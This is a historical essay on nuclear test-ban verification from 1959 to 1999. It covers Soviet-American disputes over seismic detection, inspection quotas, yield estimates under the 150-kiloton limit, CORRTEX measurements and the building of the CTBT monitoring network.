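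Romney presented the Hardtack II results, and some of the Soviet objections to them were substantial. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The two sides also had reason to disagree about which readings to count. A layer of slower rock deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from places roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an event, so stations in this "shadow zone" receive weak signals. The Americans included those readings in their average, which lowered the estimated magnitudes of the two explosions and so raised the estimated number of earthquakes that resembled them. The Soviet scientists left them out and concluded that there would be fewer such earthquakes than the 1958 experts had thought, rather than more.

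The dispute over instruments rested partly on translation. In the second week, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as requiring different things of the seismometers. The only American fluent in Russian at the 1958 conference had left before the final texts were ready. To settle the matter, the Americans built an instrument to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading was clearly worse at showing the first movement. The Soviet delegation still held that the Hardtack II recordings were irrelevant.

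Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented decoupling with Latter and admitted that his 1958 calculations had been wrong. He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. After several meetings the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said that nobody had proved it would work in practice. This was nearly true at the time, since the British could offer only a few small TNT experiments and the first Cowboy explosion took place the day before the group broke up.

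The two sides also disagreed on when an event should qualify for on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation wanted positive signs of an explosion before any inspection. The Western scientists replied that no such signs were known and proposed rules that, by Soviet estimates, would have made most recorded events eligible for inspection. However, studies by the Stanford Research Institute during Hardtack II had found that inspectors would have only a small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a hidden underground test. The American delegation mentioned this finding but chose not to press it.

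The group could not write a joint finding, so it attached three national statements to its report. On 29 December, Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). He declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would announce any resumption in advance.

He was right about the Soviet scientists, who apparently could not accept any finding that made the 1958 system look weaker or called for more inspections. But the Americans were also constrained, even without written orders. Fisk told the conference that they had to be "as careful and as conservative as we could". Barth observes that the scientists divided along national lines over instruments, theory and the handling of data. If the dispute had been only about facts, each country's specialists would probably have disagreed among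 themselves, as the Americans had in 1958.

### Bargaining over the number of inspections

In February 1960 the United States offered to set aside the problem of small explosions by banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which Americans then equated with about 20 kilotons. It would also accept a yearly quota of inspections covering about 30 per cent of unexplained events, or some 20 inspections in the Soviet Union, instead of demanding a visit to every one. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that all three powers also stopped testing below it while they did joint research. Eisenhower agreed to a temporary halt if the parties first signed a treaty with an agreed inspection quota.

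The leaders meant to settle the quota and the length of the halt at a summit in Paris in May 1960. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane shortly before the meeting, and the summit collapsed. John Kennedy's administration revived the proposal in 1961, but the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. It had evidently begun preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. Talks restarted in 1962 in a larger forum.

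| Date | Yearly inspections the US wanted in the Soviet Union | Number the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number given |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| First half of 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Comprehensive ban set aside | Offer withdrawn |

An invented example shows what these numbers could achieve. Suppose monitors cannot explain 100 events in a year, five of which are hidden tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Seven inspections miss all five tests with a probability of

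(93 × 92 × 91 × 90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.69

so they catch at least one about 31 per cent of the time. Three inspections would do so about 14 per cent of the time, and 20 about 68 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors always find proof when they visit the right place. If they found it only half the time, seven inspections would succeed in about one year in six.

Real inspections would target the events that looked most suspicious. A Defense Department official had argued in December 1958 that random visits would protect the United States fairly well, because Moscow could never know which event inspectors would choose. But a government with only seven visits would improve its odds by choosing them based on the seismic record, intelligence reports and the location. A careful cheat would respond by testing where earthquakes are common, or just after one. Inspectors would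 also have far fewer chances to catch a cheat who needed only one hidden test than one who needed five.

Better seismology could help more than extra visits, because it reduced the number of events that needed explaining. By 1962 researchers had found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100. Data from Project Vela suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year above that level would remain unidentified. Seven random visits would have a 47 per cent chance of reaching a single hidden test among 15 unidentified events, but only a 7 per cent chance if there were 100.

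The United States asked for fewer inspections as the data improved, but the reduction was smaller than its own formula implied. In 1960, it had asked for 20 inspections, which represented 30 per cent of the unidentified events. Thirty per cent of the later estimate of 10 to 15 larger events would have been three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer, but the United States asked for seven. The comparison is not exact, because the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold in 1962, and a comprehensive ban would also have to cover the many smaller events.

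Some of the new evidence was worrying. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt bed in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it, and its signal was stronger than that of the 5-kiloton Logan test. But differences in the Earth's crust led seismologists to calculate a depth of about 130 kilometres, at which the event would have counted as an earthquake. The true depth was about 350 metres. Under the Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules, the site would also have fallen outside the area open to inspectors.

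### Technical doubt, opposition and secrecy

The technical problem was real in 1959. Bethe and the president's science advisers favoured a ban and had reason to defend the 1958 findings, yet they accepted that those findings were too optimistic. Later work showed that the revised American estimates were far too pessimistic. Romney had estimated that seismologists would be unable to tell 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China from 5-kiloton explosions, but Richards and Zavales put the number at roughly zero.

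He had estimated that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above occurred worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated a good network's ability to detect small events, and had assumed that explosions everywhere produced signals like those in Nevada. He equated magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kilotons, but it turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves much better. The threshold that Moscow accepted in March 1960 would therefore have restricted Soviet testing far more tightly than American testing.

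An early clue to this last error came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported a signal equal to that of a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter did not accept the claim because the engineers gave no supporting details. Those details would have strengthened the Soviet argument that monitoring was easier than the Americans thought, so in this instance secrecy may have prolonged a dispute over facts.

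Opponents of a ban made use of the doubts. The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed an atmosphere-only treaty on 23 December 1958, before the Berkner panel had studied whether the system could be improved. Jacobson and Stein point out that the United States dropped its demand for wider progress on disarmament only after the new seismic data had raised other serious obstacles. In early 1963 Republican critics in Congress attacked the idea of a comprehensive treaty even as the monitoring estimates improved, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved one. But opposition does not fully explain why the talks stalled, since Eisenhower and Kennedy both kept negotiating and the United States cut the inspection quota it demanded by nearly two-thirds.

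The number of inspections the Soviet Union would accept, by contrast, depended little on technical evidence. It was three in 1961, zero for much of 1962 and then two or three again, while estimates of how hard a ban would be to monitor changed several times. Soviet negotiators said throughout that the number was a political matter and that inspectors would spy. The dispute seems to have been over access, so better seismology could help only by persuading the United States to ask for fewer inspections.

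By 1963 neither side had a scientific need for the number of inspections it was defending. Some participants thought five was the natural compromise, according to the National Academies, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that getting his colleagues to accept three had used up his influence with them. In the example above, five inspections catch a cheat 23 per cent of the time, and it is hard to believe that either country's safety depended on whether the figure was 14, 23 or 31. A deal on five would not have been enough anyway, because the two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would host.

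Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, blamed the failure to agree on a full ban on political and military conservatism on both sides. His explanation fits the last year of the talks well, but it understates the effect of the 1959 technical dispute, which took up more than a year and led Washington to seek a partial ban instead of a comprehensive one. By the time the seismology improved, the U-2 affair and new Soviet tests had made an agreement harder to reach.

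### The 1963 treaty and what monitors could do later

Heavy testing in 1961 and 1962 had sharply increased fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, which made a smaller treaty attractive. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting on a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban and settle for a partial one. The American delegation included the seismologist Frank Press, but when it asked for him to meet Soviet seismologists, its hosts replied that all of them were away or unavailable.

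Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It prohibits tests in the three environments Khrushchev had named, and any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It has no inspections or control posts, because each side trusted its own national technical means to detect such tests. Other underground tests remained legal. Only underground tests had led to years of argument about how to tell them from earthquakes.

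The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded a vigorous programme of underground testing in return for supporting the treaty, and Kennedy agreed. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. The Joint Chiefs' demand also shows that an important part of the American government had interests that conflicted with a comprehensive ban, and no monitoring network could have removed that conflict.

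Richards and Zavales argue that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had required in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. The main advance was a new way to tell explosions from earthquakes. A shallow earthquake sends waves through the Earth's interior and strong, slow waves along the surface. An explosion with equally strong interior waves produces surface waves about six times weaker on average. Seismologists began publishing this result in 1963, too late for the negotiations. A later study found that, for events of magnitude 4.5 and above, depth or a location far out at sea identified 90 per cent as earthquakes, and comparing the two kinds of waves identified all the rest.

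The claim is convincing for ordinary tests above magnitude 4.75, the threshold that the United States proposed in 1960 and 1961, although Richards and Zavales note that the existing stations would still have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia. The claim is weaker for the comprehensive ban that Kennedy sought in 1963, which would also have covered smaller explosions and decoupled ones. The unbuilt Geneva network would have helped to detect those. Richards and Zavales estimate that it could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, which produce signals one-tenth the size of the smallest that American officials then hoped to detect.

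## Estimating Soviet explosions under the 150-kiloton limit

The 1963 treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Academies describe it as a hurried agreement. The two leaders had a summit scheduled but no treaty on long-range missiles to sign, and Nixon was a month away from resigning over Watergate. A high limit avoided the long-running dispute over inspections and let the weapons laboratories keep testing.

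The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with monitoring. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. The limit did not take effect until spring 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads.

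A yield limit requires analysts to measure a nuclear explosion, while a complete ban only requires them to establish that one took place. Seismic stations all over the world record a 150-kiloton explosion clearly, and analysts can easily distinguish it from an earthquake, but telling 140 kilotons from 160 is much harder. Weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly either, so a side understanding excused "one or two slight unintended breaches per year".

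The negotiators knew that yields would be hard to measure, so they agreed that each side would describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two explosions in each distinct area. The other side could then calibrate its instruments. But the exchange would happen only when the treaty was ratified. Gerald Ford did not want a Senate debate during his 1976 election campaign, and Jimmy Carter preferred to pursue a comprehensive ban. Both countries said they would observe the limit anyway, so the United States had to check compliance without the calibration data.

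### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield, *Y*, in kilotons from the seismic magnitude, *m*, with the formula

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10. Since log 1 is zero, *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield.

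Typical values for the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, are *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. For a magnitude of 6.1, log *Y* is then (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, and the yield is about 158 kilotons. If *a* is 4.05, closer to the value for Nevada, log *Y* is 2.73 and the yield is about 540 kilotons. The same recording could come from a test near the legal limit or from one more than three times as large. An error of 0.1 in *a* changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent.

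The constant *a* differs because of the rock deep beneath the sites. In the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic verification, the Office of Technology Assessment explains that Nevada lies in a geologically young region, where hot, possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. The United States had derived its formula from its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, where the deep rock is also hot, so it overestimated the yields of explosions in Kazakhstan.

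American officials had early evidence that the Nevada formula could overestimate explosions at other sites. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could also measure the difference without going to the Soviet sites. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) compared two kinds of waves from 33 Soviet explosions. Hot rock weakens waves that pass through the Earth's interior but has little effect on the slow waves that travel along the surface. When applied to the interior waves, the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the yields estimated from the surface waves. To make the two estimates agree, Evernden and Marsh had to subtract about 0.35 from the magnitudes of explosions on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 from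 those at Semipalatinsk.

An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing stress already stored in the rock, which makes the surface-wave method less reliable. A separate method avoids this problem by using the arrival times of interior waves, which hot rock delays as well as weakens. The Soviet Union had published arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk for decades, and these also implied a correction of 0.45.

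After 1976 the magnitude of the largest signals from Semipalatinsk rose from 5.8 to 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula for large Nevada tests, equivalent to *a* = 3.96 and *b* = 0.8, shows how much the correction changes the yield estimate at magnitude 6.2.

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Origin of the correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula, uncorrected | 631 kilotons |
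| 0.2 | Official US practice from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Best fit for Novaya Zemlya | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Best fit for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

### The charges of Soviet violations

Almost as soon as the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. That precaution was reasonable for military planning, but it made the estimates a poor basis for accusations because legal tests near the limit looked like violations.

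By 1982 Ronald Reagan had decided that the treaty needed stronger verification before the United States could ratify it. The Soviet Union refused to renegotiate a text that both countries' leaders had already signed. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. Two months later the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. According to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, those who believed that Moscow was cheating estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons. The table shows that a small correction, or none, produces figures in that range.

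Many seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that the treaty had restrained Soviet warhead development. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory also found no evidence of cheating, which is perhaps more telling because it designed American nuclear weapons and had no wish to see testing end.

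The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same methods to both countries' tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, as did roughly the same number of American ones. Random errors in the estimates would produce that pattern if both countries tested up to the limit and neither cheated.

The estimated yields of Soviet warheads provided a check that did not depend on surface waves. American intelligence agencies had estimated from other evidence that the warheads on new Soviet missiles yielded 300 to 600 kilotons. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had conducted five tests of magnitude 6.4 to 6.5 on Novaya Zemlya. The official correction gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for these tests, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument assumes that the Soviet Union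 had tested the warheads at full yield.

The seismic evidence was strong enough to refute claims of 300 kilotons or more, but it could not settle whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit by 20 or 30. Even with the full correction, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk at 155 to 195 kilotons, with an average of about 175. They suspected that a small error in the formula or an effect of the local rock had raised the estimates, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. But they could not rule out that the tests had slightly exceeded the limit.

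Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty that remained. The government rated its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300, but a 300-kiloton test would give a reading of 150 or less only about one time in 40. A 200-kiloton test would do so about one time in five. If the errors were random and independent, a state that fired five such tests would have less than one chance in 2,000 of getting all five readings under the limit.

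Analysts could reduce random error by combining different kinds of waves. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. Two methods that each have a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Combining methods does not correct a wrong value of *a*, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. Analysts needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site to correct that error.

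By 1987, according to Evernden and Marsh, the government was moving towards the proper correction. But officials kept making the accusation that the earlier estimates had prompted. In June 1988 the director of the arms-control agency told Congress that the evidence for a likely violation had grown stronger. When asked for the reasoning, he replied that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating the lack of proof that the Soviet Union had complied as evidence that it had not. George Bush's administration did not soften the charge until February 1990, when it wrote that past evidence had "suggested" tests above the limit.

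### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. The stations used American instruments, and scientists from the University of California at San Diego did much of the work. The agreement came two decades after the failed bargaining over automatic stations.

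The stations offered a direct way to measure the geological bias. Waves from a distant earthquake pass through the deep rock beneath a test site on their way up to a seismometer, just as waves from an explosion pass through it on their way down. If seismometers record the same earthquake more strongly in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, the difference shows how much more energy the Nevada rock absorbs. Evernden and Marsh called such recordings the ideal evidence, but the Soviet Union had never published any.

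Soviet engineers also set off chemical explosions of known size near the site. The stations clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. This was good evidence that seismometers inside the country could detect very small explosions, but it was less useful for judging tests near 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to record in their first months.

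The project had more effect on the argument about access. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. If the administration's main concern had been the accuracy of its estimates, it would have had good reason to accept the plan.

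### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted a different instrument, CORRTEX, which American laboratories had developed in the mid-1970s. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and shorts it out, starting at the point nearest the device. Equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts use this to calculate how fast the shock wave is spreading.

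For rocks like those at the American test sites, the Los Alamos laboratory used a formula that can be written as

*R* = 6.29 × *Y*^0.175 × *t*^0.475

Here *R* is the distance in metres that the shock has travelled and *t* is the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled 15.1 metres, and the shock from a 200-kiloton explosion 15.9 metres. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device therefore changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the surveyors have to measure that distance very precisely.

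The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, and described it as a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine object that the CORRTEX cable, like a seismometer, records the motion of rock, so the yield estimate depends on knowing how that rock behaves. For a 62-kiloton test in granite, analysts who used a long stretch of the cable data got an average of 110 kilotons. When they used a shorter stretch, chosen on the basis of earlier tests, they got 60. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site had been calibrated. CORRTEX also requires preparation beside a known explosion, so it cannot detect a secret one.

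In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try measuring yields with cables in the ground at each other's test sites. In June 1988 they exchanged the calibration data promised in 1974. Each country then carried out one nuclear explosion for the Joint Verification Experiment, and visiting scientists from the other country measured its yield with the cables. Both countries also measured the yields with their distant seismic stations to compare the two methods.

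The American explosion, in Nevada, came first. According to press reports, the CORRTEX cables gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from a distance. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' preferred instrument had shown them violating the treaty. The State Department replied that the test had complied, and it was probably right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test will give a reading above 150 about three times in ten. The United States had for years drawn a much harsher conclusion from similar readings of Soviet tests.

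The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, combined data from surface and interior seismic waves to estimate a yield of 113 kilotons. They used calibration curves from earlier work, so they had not adjusted their method to fit the result. The US government refused to release the official yield or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier Soviet tests, although van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had agreed to publication.

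More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from its recordings were within 30 per cent of the published ones. Four explosions are a small sample, and the published yields came from the country under suspicion, but the match was as close as the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

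### What unlocked ratification

The two governments completed a new verification protocol in 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provides for both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of the shock wave when a planned test exceeds 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously to the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions on 25 September. Ratification followed on 11 December, more than 14 years after the limit took effect.

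The Center credits the success of the Joint Verification Experiment. The sequence of events partly supports this. The Reagan administration had said that it could not ratify without better measurements of yield, and had named the instrument it wanted. The experiment showed that foreign teams could use that instrument at a working test site. The administration then dropped the charge of likely violations and sent the treaty to the Senate. If American officials had objected only as a pretext, they would probably have found a new objection once they had the instrument they wanted.

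But most of the relevant science was much older. CORRTEX had existed since the mid-1970s, and seismologists had demonstrated the geological bias by 1971. The main change between 1983 and 1987 was that the Soviet Union agreed to reopen the treaty and let Americans measure its tests. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. His government stopped testing for 19 months, admitted the American seismologists and then accepted CORRTEX, even though it maintained that seismic methods were good enough. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that Moscow had not wanted "to offend" Washington while it sought agreements on strategic and conventional forces. That suggests Moscow was making a political concession, since it had no technical reason to prefer CORRTEX.

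The change of leader is also an incomplete explanation. In 1976, under Brezhnev, the Soviet Union accepted foreign observers with instruments for some large peaceful explosions, and it later agreed in principle to ten automatic seismic stations on its territory as part of a comprehensive ban. Soviet resistance to access had therefore weakened before, when Moscow wanted the agreement on offer. In the early 1980s, Washington was asking Moscow to reopen a signed treaty while refusing to negotiate the comprehensive ban that Moscow wanted.

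Gorbachev's willingness to allow access probably mattered more than anything the experiment measured. But the experiment gave the negotiators a tested procedure to write into the protocol, and it let an administration that had accused Moscow of cheating change its position without admitting a mistake. Better seismology had largely answered the question of cheating by the mid-1980s, but that alone did not end the official accusation, which continued for several more years.

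Van der Vink and Paine mostly blame Washington for the delay. They think opponents of a comprehensive ban there used the argument over yields to keep attention off the ban. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, gave a similar account in 1988, writing that some people in government saw the limits of CORRTEX as virtues because time spent on a method that could not monitor a complete ban helped postpone one. When the Bush administration submitted the treaty in 1990, it said the new arrangements would have to operate for an unspecified period before it could consider further restrictions on testing.

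## Building a monitoring network before the comprehensive test ban

The measurements that settled the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit were of little use for a complete ban, which would need a network that could detect small explosions anywhere in the world. Seismologists from many countries had been designing such a network in Geneva since 1976, though their governments were not negotiating a ban for most of the next 20 years.

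### Two decades of trials

The Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, on a Swedish proposal. The group's full title described its task as considering international measures "to detect and identify seismic events". It did not mention nuclear tests or a treaty, which probably helped the group survive. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a comprehensive ban in 1977, but strong opposition inside the Carter administration helped prevent a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The Reagan administration did not resume the talks. The scientists kept meeting, with a long-term mandate, leaders they chose themselves and large contributions from research institutes in their own countries.

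The new group first described its system in reports from 1978 and 1979 and, unlike the experts of 1958, tested what it had designed. It distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data were short lists of measurements that station staff read off a recording, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. Level II data were the recordings themselves.

In the first full trial, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly Level I data, which were compact enough to send over the telegraph links that weather services used. But an analyst abroad could not use these data to check whether a colleague had misread the trace. In August 1986, soon after agreeing to admit American seismologists to the area around Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union proposed also exchanging Level II data, the full recordings. The group redesigned its system around these recordings and tested it in 1991. A third trial began in 1995 and was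 still running when diplomats finished the treaty the next year.

The political decision to seek a ban came from outside the group. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt to testing and told the president to plan for a comprehensive ban by 30 September 1996. Formal negotiations started in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, just inside that deadline. The group had needed eight years to reach its first full trial and seven more for its second. Without that work, negotiators in 1994 would have had to miss the deadline or accept an untested design, as the governments of 1958 nearly did. Instead, the negotiators adopted the group's seismic network and modelled three others on it.

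The trials also made a shock like Hardtack II less likely, because specialists from rival countries had already worked with the same recordings. The trials did not determine what the treaty should forbid. President Clinton first considered a temporary ban that would allow very small explosions, but in 1995 he chose a permanent ban on explosions of any yield. No seismic network, then or now, could detect violations all the way down to zero yield.

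### The treaty's four networks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. By February 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, and Tonga joined them in July. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is already building and running the International Monitoring System, and had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities by February 2026.

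The system uses all the main methods that the experts of 1958 recommended except radio signals. Seismic stations detect waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive debris, which is still the only proof that an explosion was nuclear.

Many seismic stations are arrays, groups of instruments spread over an area. When analysts line up the recordings and add them, the signal from a passing wave builds up while random noise partly cancels. This improves the ratio of signal to noise by at most the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 instruments could detect a signal as little as a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single instrument could detect.

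The designers aimed to detect events of magnitude 4 anywhere in the world. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes 2000) equates that, for an ordinary underground explosion, with 200 to 500 tons of TNT where rock carries seismic waves well, and with 800 tons to a few kilotons elsewhere. The CTBTO's current benchmark is about 500 tons worldwide, a tenth of the yield the Geneva system of 1958 was meant to identify. Coverage is much better in some places. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites an estimate by two specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that analysts with recordings of past tests at a site might detect a new one there of only a few tons.

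### A false alarm in the Kara Sea

On 14 August 1997 the United States observed activity at the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya. Russia said it was conducting subcritical experiments, which involve no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and which the treaty permits. These experiments use much of the same equipment as real tests. Two days later, there was a small tremor in the region.

Sykes used press reports and public seismic data to reconstruct what followed. Government analysts first located the tremor with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the position of an old nuclear test as its location. On 18 August the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and American diplomats protested in Moscow.

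The treaty's prototype data centre had placed the tremor well out to sea within hours, and within weeks seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain had identified it as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. Two months later, a White House official still called its origin ambiguous. In November the CIA conceded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear but maintained that experts could not say for certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

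The analysts had combined two weak signs. Permitted experiments can look like preparations for a test, and small earthquakes are common enough for one to follow such activity by chance. A tremor with a poorly estimated location then seemed to confirm what they already suspected. The tremor was also very small, equivalent to an ordinary underground explosion of about 50 tons, a hundredth of the size that had divided the experts in 1958. But President Clinton was about to send the treaty to the Senate, and the apparent failure to identify the tremor was front-page news.

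### The Senate vote of 1999

The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, kept the treaty off the Senate floor for two years and then, on 30 September 1999, abruptly scheduled a vote. Opponents had been preparing in secret for months, while the administration had put no senior official in charge of winning support. Three days after Lott's announcement, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, and that Russia might have carried out two that month. On 13 October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes for approval.

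Decoupling, the muffling of an explosion in a large cavity, dominated the argument over verification. Lott quoted an intelligence official as saying that it could weaken a signal by a factor of 70, so that a 70-kiloton test would look like a one-kiloton test. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that North Korea, China and Russia could all conduct significant tests undetected. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, objected more generally that nobody could verify a limit of zero.

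Sykes's reply to the first two claims is convincing. The Office of Technology Assessment had calculated that fully muffling even a five-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 820 metres would require a cavity large enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. On the same basis, a 70-kiloton explosion would require a cavity with a radius of about 104 metres, or some 4.7 million cubic metres. Dissolving that much salt would take about 33 million cubic metres of water. In hard rock, Sykes found three large existing caverns whose depth was known and possibly adequate, and estimated that they could muffle at most about 1.5 kilotons.

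He also examined one of the two suspected Russian tests, on 23 September 1999. Norwegian seismologists could have detected an event as small as magnitude 1.84 at the site that day but detected nothing. An ordinary explosion would therefore have been smaller than about one ton, and a fully muffled one probably no larger than 15 tons.

Woolsey's objection is harder to dismiss. Sykes did not claim that monitors could catch every test of ten tons. He judged the network by the official American goal of identifying hidden explosions of a few kilotons, and argued that Russia would learn nothing from a test of 15 tons or less that it could not learn from permitted experiments. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all nuclear tests while others tested up to the limit of detection. Better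 seismometers could lower that limit, but they could not show how much a weapon designer learns from a test just below it.

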